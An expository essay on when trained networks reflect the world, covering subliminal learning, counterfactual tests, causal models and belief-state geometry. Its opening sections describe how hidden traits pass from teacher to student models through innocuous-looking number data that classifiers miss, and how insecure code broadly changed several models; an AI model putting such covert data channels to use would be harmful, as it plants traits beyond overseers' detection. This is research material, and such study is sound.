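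*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, which came from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. Each setting had one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds gave a similar gap. The effect of a dataset therefore depends heavily on which model is trained on it.

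Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, transfer between different models was common, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. This kind of transfer is less mysterious because the training signal contains direct information about the trait, such as the teacher's probability for "bear", even when no bear appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the trait barely transferred from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

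### What carries the signal, and how fragile is it?

Part of the signal may be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws matching the frequencies of the first numbers in its lists. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced transfer, so the order must matter there. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-preferring teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It did little better than chance, so a student can evidently pick up a pattern that such a classifier would miss.

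Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the numbers. One student trained to imitate a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same introduction as in training, and in 12.9% without it. These results are good evidence that the effect is fragile in those models, but the claim about LoRA does not hold in general, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia while training all the weights with plain gradient descent.

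A student can also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related preferences, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues saw students choose the wolverine when their teachers loved wolves.

### Can one explanation cover all these effects?

Shared initialisation cannot explain every case. The same insecure code affected GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen, which are separate models, and any competent reader could recognise its flaws. The distances in the unnamed-cities example came from a map, so that result could not depend on shared initialisation either.

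Inference to a hidden cause could also cover the case where the student is a copy of the teacher, with the teacher's prompt as the hidden cause. The instruction to love cats makes some numbers slightly more probable, and the copy contains the same links between instruction and numbers. An ideal learner with access to those links could infer the likely instruction from many lists of numbers. A different model would have other links, so the same lists would be weaker evidence. On this view, the gradient argument describes how ordinary training could approximate the inference. This explanation is speculative, and it seems to fit poorly with Kitkana and Arora's digit networks, where the student learned from random noise and had no earlier knowledge of digits.

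The explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is responding to the author's apparent intent, giving a harmless reason for the same code should prevent the broad change, as it did in the educational control. If the response depends on shared links inside the networks, replacing the student model should weaken it even when the data stay the same, as happened with Llama. If it depends on similarity to the training data, changing the format should matter, which Li and colleagues confirmed. No experiment has yet varied the apparent author, the format and the student model together, so it is unclear how much each contributes when all three can have an effect.

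## When does sensitivity show that a model reflects the world?

A model reflects a part of the world only if it depends on that part through its training data. Sensitivity to the data isn't enough to show this. For example, a student model that starts to favour cats after training on numbers generated by its teacher has responded to a real difference in its data, but it has learned nothing about cats.

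### A counterfactual test

Let θ be the state of the world and R the process by which people or instruments record it. The data-generating distribution is q = R(θ), and training on a dataset D drawn from q gives parameters w = A(D, s), as before. Suppose a second world θ′ differs from θ in one respect but has the same recording process R, training algorithm A and distribution of seeds. A feature of the model reflects that aspect of the world if it would have been correspondingly different had the model been trained on data from θ′.

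The word "correspondingly" matters because training amplifies tiny differences, so almost any change in the world that reaches the data will alter almost every weight. A feature therefore passes the test only if it changes with the world according to a stable rule, over a range of possible worlds and for most seeds.

Philosophers developed similar tests for signals and beliefs. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) describes a thermometer that reads 72°F. It carries information about its own room because it would not have read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature. By his definition, a signal carries the information that a claim is true only if it raises the claim's probability to 1.

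Dretske insists on certainty partly because errors build up along a chain. If each of two links is right with probability 0.91 and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability of about 0.83. The path from the world through a text to a model is such a chain, and a model trained on a finite sample can almost never meet Dretske's standard. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected to the requirement of certainty. For trained models, it is more useful to ask how much, and how reliably, a feature would have differed if the world had been different.

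In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book, Nozick (1988) applies a counterfactual test to knowledge. A person's true belief tracks the truth if they would not hold it if it were false, and would hold it if it were true. The second condition is needed for cases like that of a man in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. His belief meets the first condition, because he would not hold it if he were not in the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he does not know where he is. Engineers could do the same to a language model by training it on documents that truthfully describe its own training. The model would then give correct answers about itself, but only because the engineers happened to write the truth.

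Nozick's conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, much as a susceptibility describes only the effects of small changes to one distribution. *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* mentions Sherri Roush's alternative, which uses conditional probabilities and would therefore suit models whose answers vary with the random seed.

### More rain, or more records of rain?

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and an archive holds one record for each day. A model that learns the rate of rain from the archive will learn 30%. If the archive's staff instead enter every rainy day twice, every 100 days produce 60 rainy records and 70 dry ones. The learned rate is then 60/130, or about 46%, although the weather has not changed.

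If each rainy day gets k records, the learned odds of rain are k times the true odds. The table gives the learned rate for two climates and two ways of keeping the archive.

| True rate of rain | One record per rainy day | Two records per rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 46% |
| 46% | 46% | 63% |

The learned rate rises with the true rate in both columns, so it passes the counterfactual test as long as the recording stays fixed. It passes even in the right-hand column, where it is always too high, so a parameter can reflect the world without being accurate. A thermometer that reads two degrees too warm, for example, still reflects the temperature, and anyone who knows about the error can correct for it.

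But the learned rate also rises from left to right, where only the record-keeping differs. A change of climate and a change of staff policy would produce the same archive if it had no dates, and any influence function or susceptibility computed from it would also be the same. As with the colour of bananas, to tell the two causes apart one has to know how the world and the recording each affect q, or vary them separately.

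If the records include dates, a learner could detect the duplicates and count each day once. However, a model trained to predict the next record would still do best by giving rain a probability of 46%. It might also represent the correct rate internally and use it for other purposes, but its loss on the archive would not show this.

### When nothing changes

A feature that does not respond to a change is just as hard to interpret. Suppose we train several networks on simulated pendulums, using a different range of lengths for each network, and find an internal quantity that is the same in all of them. The quantity might have no effect on the networks' predictions, or it might represent the strength of gravity, which was the same in every simulation and so should be represented the same way in every network.

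To tell these apart, we can change gravity in the simulator and retrain. For a network trained on real pendulums, we could instead alter the internal quantity. If the predicted swings speed up or slow down as they would under different gravity, the network is using the quantity correctly. This test gives weaker evidence than retraining because it does not show that the network learned the quantity from the data.

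Deleting data can also mislead because a model can be sensitive to a fact without being sensitive to any single record of it. If thousands of documents name a country's capital, removing any one of them will probably leave the model's answer unchanged. But if the country had chosen another capital, nearly all those documents would have been different, and so would the answer. Insensitivity can also be useful. The median of a set of weather readings resists extreme values, which is desirable if they come from a broken instrument but not if the weather was really extreme.

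### Two worlds with the same data

Some differences between worlds leave no trace in the data. Let X and Y be normally distributed with mean 0. In one world X causes Y:

Y = 0.6X + noise with variance 0.64

In the other, Y causes X:

X = 0.6Y + noise with variance 0.64

In both worlds, X and Y have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. These numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so a regression of Y on X gives the same slope, 0.6. The worlds differ only when somebody intervenes. If we force X to equal 2, the average of Y becomes 1.2 in the first world and stays at 0 in the second, but the regression predicts 1.2 in both.

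When R(θ) = R(θ′), both worlds produce the same training distribution, so no feature of the trained model can depend on which one is real. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not change this. A learner may still favor one direction because of a built-in assumption, but it would favor the same direction in the other world.

Records of a change can show whether X causes Y or Y causes X when the original data fit both equally well. Suppose someone raises Y by 1 in every case and we see only the new values of X. The average of X rises to 0.6 if Y causes X and stays at 0 if X causes Y. Language models may have access to much evidence of this kind, since people often write down what happened after they did something. How much a model learns from these records depends on how accurately people report what happened.

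### What an agent must learn in order to adapt

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general connection between coping with such changes and knowing what causes what. The paper considers an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is the best achievable average score minus its own average score. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

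The environment can then shift. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it at some value or adding a constant to it. A mixture carries out one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. If the agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, we can use its decisions to work out the whole causal network of variables that affect the score, including variables the agent never observes.

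The proof relies on finding points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. We want to know the probability p that the lawn is wet when someone forces the sprinkler on, but we can observe only the bets. The agent bets on wet when the sprinkler is forced on, so p is at least one half, and it bets on dry when a cover keeps the lawn dry.

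Now mix the two. With probability q someone forces the sprinkler on, and otherwise the cover is in place. The lawn is wet with probability qp, so the agent should switch its bet where qp = 1/2. If we see it switch at q = 0.625, then

p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8

We repeat the procedure to find the probability of a wet lawn with the sprinkler forced off. This time the agent bets on dry, so we mix in an intervention that makes the lawn wet. If the bet switches when the sprinkler is forced off with probability 0.714, the probability of a wet lawn without the sprinkler is 0.3. This differs from 0.8, so the sprinkler must affect the lawn. Richens and Everitt extend this method to any finite network by working back from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes.

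We can still recover the probabilities approximately from an imperfect agent, and for small regret the possible error grows in proportion to the regret. If our bettor's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the inferred p lies between 0.73 and 0.89. A cause that changes the probability by only a few percentage points could then go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret, and they successfully tested the recovery procedure on simulated environments with two hidden variables.

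The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.
- Its decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect its score. This covers classification and betting but not steering a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks.
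- No single way of deciding is best under every distribution. Otherwise the agent could adapt without knowing anything about its environment.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of another and the score depends only on its average, the agent's decisions contain no trace of that variable. Such exceptions have probability zero if one draws the network's numbers from a smooth distribution.

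The strictest requirement is low regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. Nobody can test a large model this way, so good results on a few new datasets do not show that it has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, but they have not proved how much.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two causal structures equally well, no training method can guarantee low regret in both after every shift, as the regression with slope 0.6 illustrates. Testing on the original distribution does not reveal this problem.

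### Who adapts, the model or its training?

Richens and Everitt's agent adjusts to a new environment without further training, whereas the counterfactual test retrains the model in another world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps relate the two by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

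In their example, a mouse can go left or right on a patch of ice. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right and 0.3 by going left. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start to go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

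A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore count together as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. The trained policy is frozen and generally would not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

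Training can likewise make a language model's parameters reflect the world, even if the finished model could not adjust when the world changed. But reflecting the world does not make something an agent. A thermometer responds to the temperature without pursuing any outcome, and a model trained only to predict text could reflect the world without pursuing one either.

Kenton and colleagues also distinguish a change that persists across all trials, which the mouse can learn about, from a change in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. Moving the cheese once will not alter the mouse's habits. Similarly, a model's parameters can reflect only conditions that held while people recorded the training data. Anything specific to the current situation has to reach the model through its input.

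### World models inside a trained network

A network with fixed parameters can still represent the situation that its current input describes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define when it does so. In their main example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. The world is the living room, and the proposed world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. Let ω be the state of the room, α(ω) the camera image, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the image into internal activations. The activations contain the world model if a simple function g recovers the position m(ω):

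g(f₁(α(ω))) = m(ω)

In practice the two sides need only agree approximately. The function g is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, and it is often a weighted sum. The probe must be simple because a complicated one could work out the position from the image by itself, and its success would then not be evidence of what the network had done. Even a weighted sum is flexible when it has many inputs. With 1,000 activations and 800 examples, it can usually match any set of labels exactly, so researchers have to test the probe on examples it has not seen.

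A successful probe can still be uninformative, so Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out such cases. They call a world model learned if no function as simple as the probe can read it directly from the input. They consider it unsettled whether the maps of the world that probes find in language models are learned in this sense, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of social and geographical relations. They call a world model emergent if no simple function can read it from the output. A network that has to report sentiment, for example, must contain information about sentiment, so a probe that finds it is uninformative.

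The remaining condition is that the property must affect the network's output, since a probe might read a property that the later layers ignore. Li and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed this neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron therefore influenced the output as well as matching the reviewer's mood, although it did not determine every character.

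This definition and the counterfactual test are used to test for different things. A probe compares inputs, so it needs a property that varies between them, such as the mood of each reviewer. Most general facts, such as which city is the capital of France, are the same for every input, so testing whether a network reflects them requires considering what it would have been like if it had learned in another world. A probe may also succeed on an untrained network because the input itself contains the property, even though such a network cannot reflect any facts about a training world. Comparing the network with a random one helps to detect this, and Li and colleagues recommend doing so when a direct comparison with the input is difficult.

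Li and colleagues also disagree with Richens and Everitt about what good behaviour can show. Li and colleagues see no point in saying that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it plays by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, however well it predicts. For Richens and Everitt, an agent has learned a causal model if its decisions under all the shifts contain the same information as the model. A vast table of correct decisions would meet this standard even if no part of it resembled a causal graph. We therefore can't use their theorem to determine whether a network contains a compact causal model, or where to look for one.

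### Does structure in the data become structure in the model?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a network must compress its data to predict well, and that representing the process that generated the data is a useful way to do so. They suggest that this process is often algorithmic, in which case a network could learn a corresponding algorithm. As evidence, they cite studies showing that networks with only linear layers learn the strongest patterns in their data earliest and most robustly. Small transformers similarly learn pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer sequences, then induction and nested brackets.

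This evidence supports the claim that data shape a model's internal structure, but not that they determine it completely, since different solutions can fit the same data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves expect learned algorithms to be messy collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. They also describe transformers that first approached a general solution to a set of regression problems and then switched to memorising them. The data source stayed the same throughout, so the structure also depended on how long the transformers were trained.

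Showing that a model reflects the world takes more evidence than showing that it reflects its data. Separately trained networks often develop similar internal features. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that these similarities may reflect the world rather than quirks of particular models, though they also cite contrary evidence. A simpler explanation is that the networks had similar data. Most image models learn from photographs that people took of everyday objects at a human scale, and most language models learn from overlapping collections of text. The networks also have similar designs and training methods. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also chose what those instruments measure.

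One possible reply is that the photographs resemble one another partly because the objects in them are real. Both explanations may be true, and similarity between models doesn't distinguish between them. Two models trained on the archive with duplicated rainy days will agree on a rain rate of 46%, but that isn't evidence that it rains that often.

Agreement between models trained on different archives is better evidence about the world than agreement between models trained on the same archive. Suppose one archive records each rainy day twice, another records each rainy day once, and a nearby river rises on 90% of rainy days. Models trained on the two archives will give different estimates of how often it rains, but the same estimate of how often the river rises on rainy days, because duplicating every rainy day leaves that proportion unchanged. If both archives relied on the same faulty river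 gauge, however, both models would reproduce its errors.

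## Do networks trained on altered worlds learn altered internal structure?

Researchers can train a network on data from a small artificial world, then change something about that world and train another, which they can't do with a real system such as the weather. Because they write the world's rules and know exactly how the data are recorded, they can often predict what a network should learn. Some experiments change the rules, while others change only how often each situation occurs.

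### Grids that percolate

Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on their percolating grids, in which a connected cluster of filled sites runs from bottom to top. The probability r of filling a site varied evenly between 0.35 and 0.6 across grids, and the network received r as part of its input. It predicted the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row.

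At most sites, the network can do little better than predict "filled" with a probability close to r. It can do better at critical sites, which must be filled for the grid to percolate. For example, if the bottom row has only one filled site, the site directly above it is critical. At a critical site, a network that uses r but ignores connections has a loss of −log r, while one that has learned the rule has a loss of nearly zero.

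Hitchcock and colleagues calculated the susceptibility of the loss to a small change in r. The overall response mostly showed how well the network fitted different parts of the training range. Early in training, moving r towards the middle of the range lowered the loss, and this effect faded as the network learned to handle every r. To isolate percolation, they kept only the part of the response that comes from critical sites:

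χ_crit(r) = −Cov_w(L_r(w), Cov_x(K(x), ℓ_crit(x, w))) / (r(1 − r))

The inner covariance is over grids with fill probability r, and the outer one is over sampled parameters. K(x) is again the number of filled sites, L_r is the loss on grids with fill probability r, and ℓ_crit is the loss at critical sites alone.

This quantity was positive throughout the range and largest for small r. Hitchcock and colleagues took this to mean that a network can learn more about percolation from sparse grids. To test this, they retrained the network on data with more sparse grids or with more dense grids. They gave each network the bottom half of new grids, had it fill in the top half, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks learned to complete the cluster sooner when trained on more sparse grids and later when trained on more dense grids.

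The prediction was correct, but only two outcomes were likely, and there is a simple reason to expect this one. At a critical site, ignoring connections increases the loss by about 1.05 when r is 0.35 and about 0.51 when r is 0.6, so the penalty is about twice as large on sparse grids. The susceptibility did better than the loss and the size of the loss gradient, neither of which ranked the values of r in a consistent order. A measure that compared two gradients gave a similar ranking to the susceptibility, but less cleanly.

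The grid size, network design and percolation rule stayed the same throughout. Hitchcock and colleagues estimated errors by repeating the sampling, but they do not describe comparing training seeds, so it is unclear how much the speed of learning varies by chance. Because the network received r as an input, its parameters did not need to store any particular value of r. The experiment identifies the grids from which the network learns percolation fastest, but it does not test whether the network would have developed different internal structure under another rule for connecting sites.

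### Colliding particles

Hitchcock and colleagues' second world is a box of 64 particles that fall and collide. A smaller transformer, with about 433,000 parameters, predicts where each particle will be a moment later and how fast it will be moving. This world has no natural dial like r, so they made one by reweighting its states:

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) exp(hψ(x))

Here ψ(x) is the total force of the collisions in state x. Raising h slightly above zero makes states with above-average collision force more common, just as raising r favoured grids with more filled sites.

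They then calculated how the loss would respond to h when only the weights of the attention heads varied. The heads are the natural place to look because only they move information between particles in this network. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, so more collisions would raise the loss. It later became negative, just as the error on colliding particles was falling rapidly. When all the weights varied, the susceptibility stayed almost flat and did not clearly change sign.

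This example shows why it can help to measure one part of a network separately. However, Hitchcock and colleagues did not retrain the network on data with more or fewer collisions, so the evidence shows only that two changes happened at the same time. Gravity and particle stiffness also stayed the same. The dial changes how often collisions occur but not what happens in them, so the experiment can't show whether the heads would have learned another collision rule under different physics. As with the grids, the study doesn't compare training seeds or systematically test the sampler's settings.

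### Where the mouse starts

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers much better evidence about seeds. The researchers trained networks to steer a mouse to cheese in an 11 by 11 grid, where the mouse earns more by arriving sooner. They used regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward, in place of the loss.

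In one version of the world, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Training typically had three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, and finally it went straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues measured how six parts of the network would respond if each starting position became slightly more common. Early in the third phase, the mouse took a near-optimal route from every start, but the starts fell into two groups with different responses. One group contained the starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, and the other contained the rest. In the first group, the mouse's earlier habit of heading for the corner already led to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple procedure for the first group and added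 a more complicated one for the second. The two groups gradually merged as training went on, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

They also trained networks in a world where the mouse and the cheese both start at random, so the data favour no direction. But in 79% of 101 networks, almost all responses for starts in one or two directions were lower than those for diagonal starts. These directions varied from network to network and depended more on the initial weights than on the randomness of later training. Someone who studied only one network might therefore have concluded that the data favoured a direction when the seed was responsible.

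Next, they changed the world by adding more episodes in which the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese. They measured every network's responses using uniformly random starts, so the extra episodes could not affect the measurement itself.

| Training starts | Networks in which only "right" stood out |
|---|---|
| All random | 13 of 101 |
| 80% random, 20% to the right of the cheese | 60 of 100 |
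| 70% random, 30% to the right of the cheese | 77 of 100 |

These differences are far too large to come from seed variation, and the effect grew with the size of the change. The rules of movement, the reward and the network's design stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that how often a situation occurs can shape the internal structure that handles it. The dependence is only statistical, though, since 23 of the 100 networks trained with the largest change lacked the expected structure.

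The structure also affects how the networks work. Elliott and colleagues recorded a network's activations before and after moving the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse. They added a growing multiple of the difference to the original activations until the network no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. In 76% of 79 networks trained on random starts, the push at the last hidden layer had to be larger on average for directions that stood out.

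But the susceptibilities did not capture all of this asymmetry. In another set of networks, trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, "right" and "down" were harder to disrupt even in the 63 networks where they did not stand out in the susceptibilities. In the networks trained on random starts, directions stood out in the susceptibilities in only 2 of 97 networks at the end of training, compared with 80 of 101 earlier, yet the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to disrupt.

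Another experiment tested whether susceptibilities measured early in training could identify important training data. In the first phase, one small group of starts had much larger susceptibilities than the other starts from which the mouse could not yet reach the cheese. In this group, either the cheese was just below the top-left corner and the mouse was on the top row, or the cheese was just to the right of the corner and the mouse was along the left wall. When the researchers removed these starts from the training data, only 67% of networks reached the third phase, compared with 91% normally and 89% when they removed the mirror-image starts instead. They also informally tried patterning, which here meant using the susceptibilities to choose a new distribution of starts, but the results were unclear.

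### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Starting positions affect how often things happen, but not the rules. To study the rules, researchers often use a hidden Markov process, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols. Researchers who know the rules can calculate what an ideal predictor would infer about the hidden state from any sequence of symbols.

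That inference is called a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T^(x) be a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief also determines the probability of every possible continuation. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows, one multiplies η by the matrices for the future symbols and then by **1**.

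*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit 0 or 1 at random. Call the states "zero next", "one next" and "random next". Before any digits appear, each has probability 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it did not come from "zero next", and it was twice as likely to come from "one next" as from "random next", which emits a 1 only half the time. The process then moves on one step, so the belief becomes 2/3 for "random next" and 1/3 for "zero next".

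In the altered world, the random digit is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The table gives the beliefs in the order "zero next", "one next", "random next".

| Digits so far | Belief with a fair random digit | Belief when it is 1 with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 1 | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.47, 0, 0.53) |
| 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) |
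| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

A belief about which of three hidden states the world is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The points for all the beliefs that can arise form a pattern called the belief geometry. Changing the world's rules moves some of these points by amounts that can be calculated and leaves others in place. If a network's activations contain this pattern, training the network in the altered world should shift its activations to match.

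The beliefs also contain information about digits beyond the next one. In the fair world, the next digit is 1 with probability 0.5 after either "1, 0" or "0, 1". But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", while after "1, 0" it is 1 with probability 0.75. A network that discarded this difference would make worse predictions one step later.

### Looking for the pattern in the activations

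Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle. The network represents each position in the sequence with 64 numbers, and the researchers fitted weighted sums of these numbers to the beliefs. The sums reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of examples held back from the fit. When the researchers randomly shuffled the beliefs among sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fit was not just a product of having 64 numbers. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

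Beliefs and next-symbol probabilities determine each other in Mess3, so experiments on it cannot establish whether a network represents beliefs or only next-symbol probabilities. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The match with beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

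A network does not need a linear representation of the beliefs to predict optimally. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without one. Ordinary training evidently tends to produce one, at least in these small cases. Their two processes have only three to five hidden states, and the main results do not compare training runs with different random seeds.

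### From a hidden rule to an attention pattern

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of Mess3 and trained a small one-layer transformer on each version. At every step, Mess3's hidden state moves to each of the two other states with probability x and otherwise stays the same. A second setting controls how clearly each symbol indicates the state.

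Suppose a symbol raises the probability of state A from 1/3 to 1/3 + e. After one more step, the probability of A is

(1/3 + e)(1 − 2x) + (2/3 − e)x = 1/3 + e(1 − 3x)

The symbol's value as evidence is therefore multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. When x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a symbol three steps back retains about 17% of its original value. The trained attention head followed nearly the same rule, giving a symbol n places back a weight roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, almost regardless of which symbol it was.

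When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. The hidden state then changes so often that evidence for A at one step is evidence against A at the next. A single head can't follow the rule because attention weights can't be negative. As the theory predicts, networks with one head captured only part of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads reached the predicted solution, in which the heads push in opposite directions and handle alternate positions.

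Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to passing the counterfactual test. A simple formula connects x, a parameter of the world, to the rate at which the network's attention fades, so we could estimate x from the network if we did not know it. For example, if the attention weight is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, then x = (1 − 0.55)/3 = 0.15. Piotrowski and colleagues also compared the predicted and observed geometry at several parameter values and found a close match. For the activations just after attention, however, the match gradually weakened when the second parameter, the probability that a state emits its own characteristic symbol, was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Their main results do not include a comparison of seeds.

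Even here, the network depends on the world only through the recorded data. If the record keeps only every second symbol, the evidence fades by a factor of 0.55² = 0.3025 between recorded symbols, and the same calculation gives x = 0.2325. The data would be identical to a complete record of a world where x really was 0.2325, so examining the network could not show which of the two it was trained on.

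Different hidden mechanisms can also produce the same stream of symbols in other ways. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest process that generates the data, even if the real mechanism is different. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) tested processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum theory, or of more exotic theories. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, learned the corresponding geometry. In the quantum case, this geometry fitted the networks' activations substantially better than a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols. We can therefore learn from the geometry how the data are organised without learning how the world physically produced them.

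### Larger worlds and larger models

A realistic world has far more hidden states than a network has dimensions, so a network would have to compress its beliefs. This is easier if the world has separate parts. Two processes with three states each have nine joint states, but if the beliefs about them are independent, three probabilities for each process are enough. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that beliefs about two agents that influence each other can stay separable in this way, provided they start uncorrelated. It also finds a separate linear representation for each agent in transformers trained on such a pair.

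Large language models can also track hidden processes that appear only in their prompts. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, weighted sums of the activations recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

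To check that the activations were specific to the process, the researchers used the activations from one process to decode the beliefs that would be correct for another. This worked well when the two processes had similar rules and poorly when they did not. The decoding still worked somewhat better than the overlap between the beliefs would suggest, so the activations must also contain some information that isn't specific to one process.

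They also edited the part of the activations that represents the belief. The models predicted about as well as before when it was replaced with the correct belief, but much worse when it was replaced with an unrelated one, so the representation affects the output. Some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B.

In all these experiments, the altered world changed the models' activations while their weights stayed fixed. Training must have given the models a general ability to infer hidden states, but the experiments do not show which features of the training data produced it.

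### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also predict a world well without learning its laws in a reusable form. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws. The masses, starting positions and velocities varied between solar systems, while the law of gravity stayed the same. The network accurately predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data.

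Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network would generalise when learning a new task. They fine-tuned it on a small dataset that gave the gravitational force at some points of a trajectory, then had it predict the force elsewhere. A network that already organised orbits by Newton's laws should need few examples, but the predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that described them and got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the part of the data they used.

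This test is one case of a general method, which they call an inductive bias probe. Suppose a walker moves along a row of five squares, and a network learns to predict legal sequences of steps. Starting from the middle, "left, right, left" ends on the same square as "left". We give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and look at its predictions for the others. After many repetitions with new labels, we compute two quantities:

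R = P(same prediction | same square)

D = P(different predictions | different squares)

A network that tracks which square the walker is on will have a high R, because it will give both of these sequences the same label. A network that tracks only which steps are legal can also have a high R. But a walker can go either way from any of the three middle squares, so this network will treat those squares alike, which lowers D. Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on movement problems of this kind and on the board game Othello, and found that the networks tended to group situations by their legal next moves.

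For planets, whose state varies continuously, they measured how well the network's prediction at one point could be inferred from its prediction at another, across many small datasets. They compared this with the same measure for an ideal learner given the true positions, velocities and masses. The network generalised very differently from the ideal learner.

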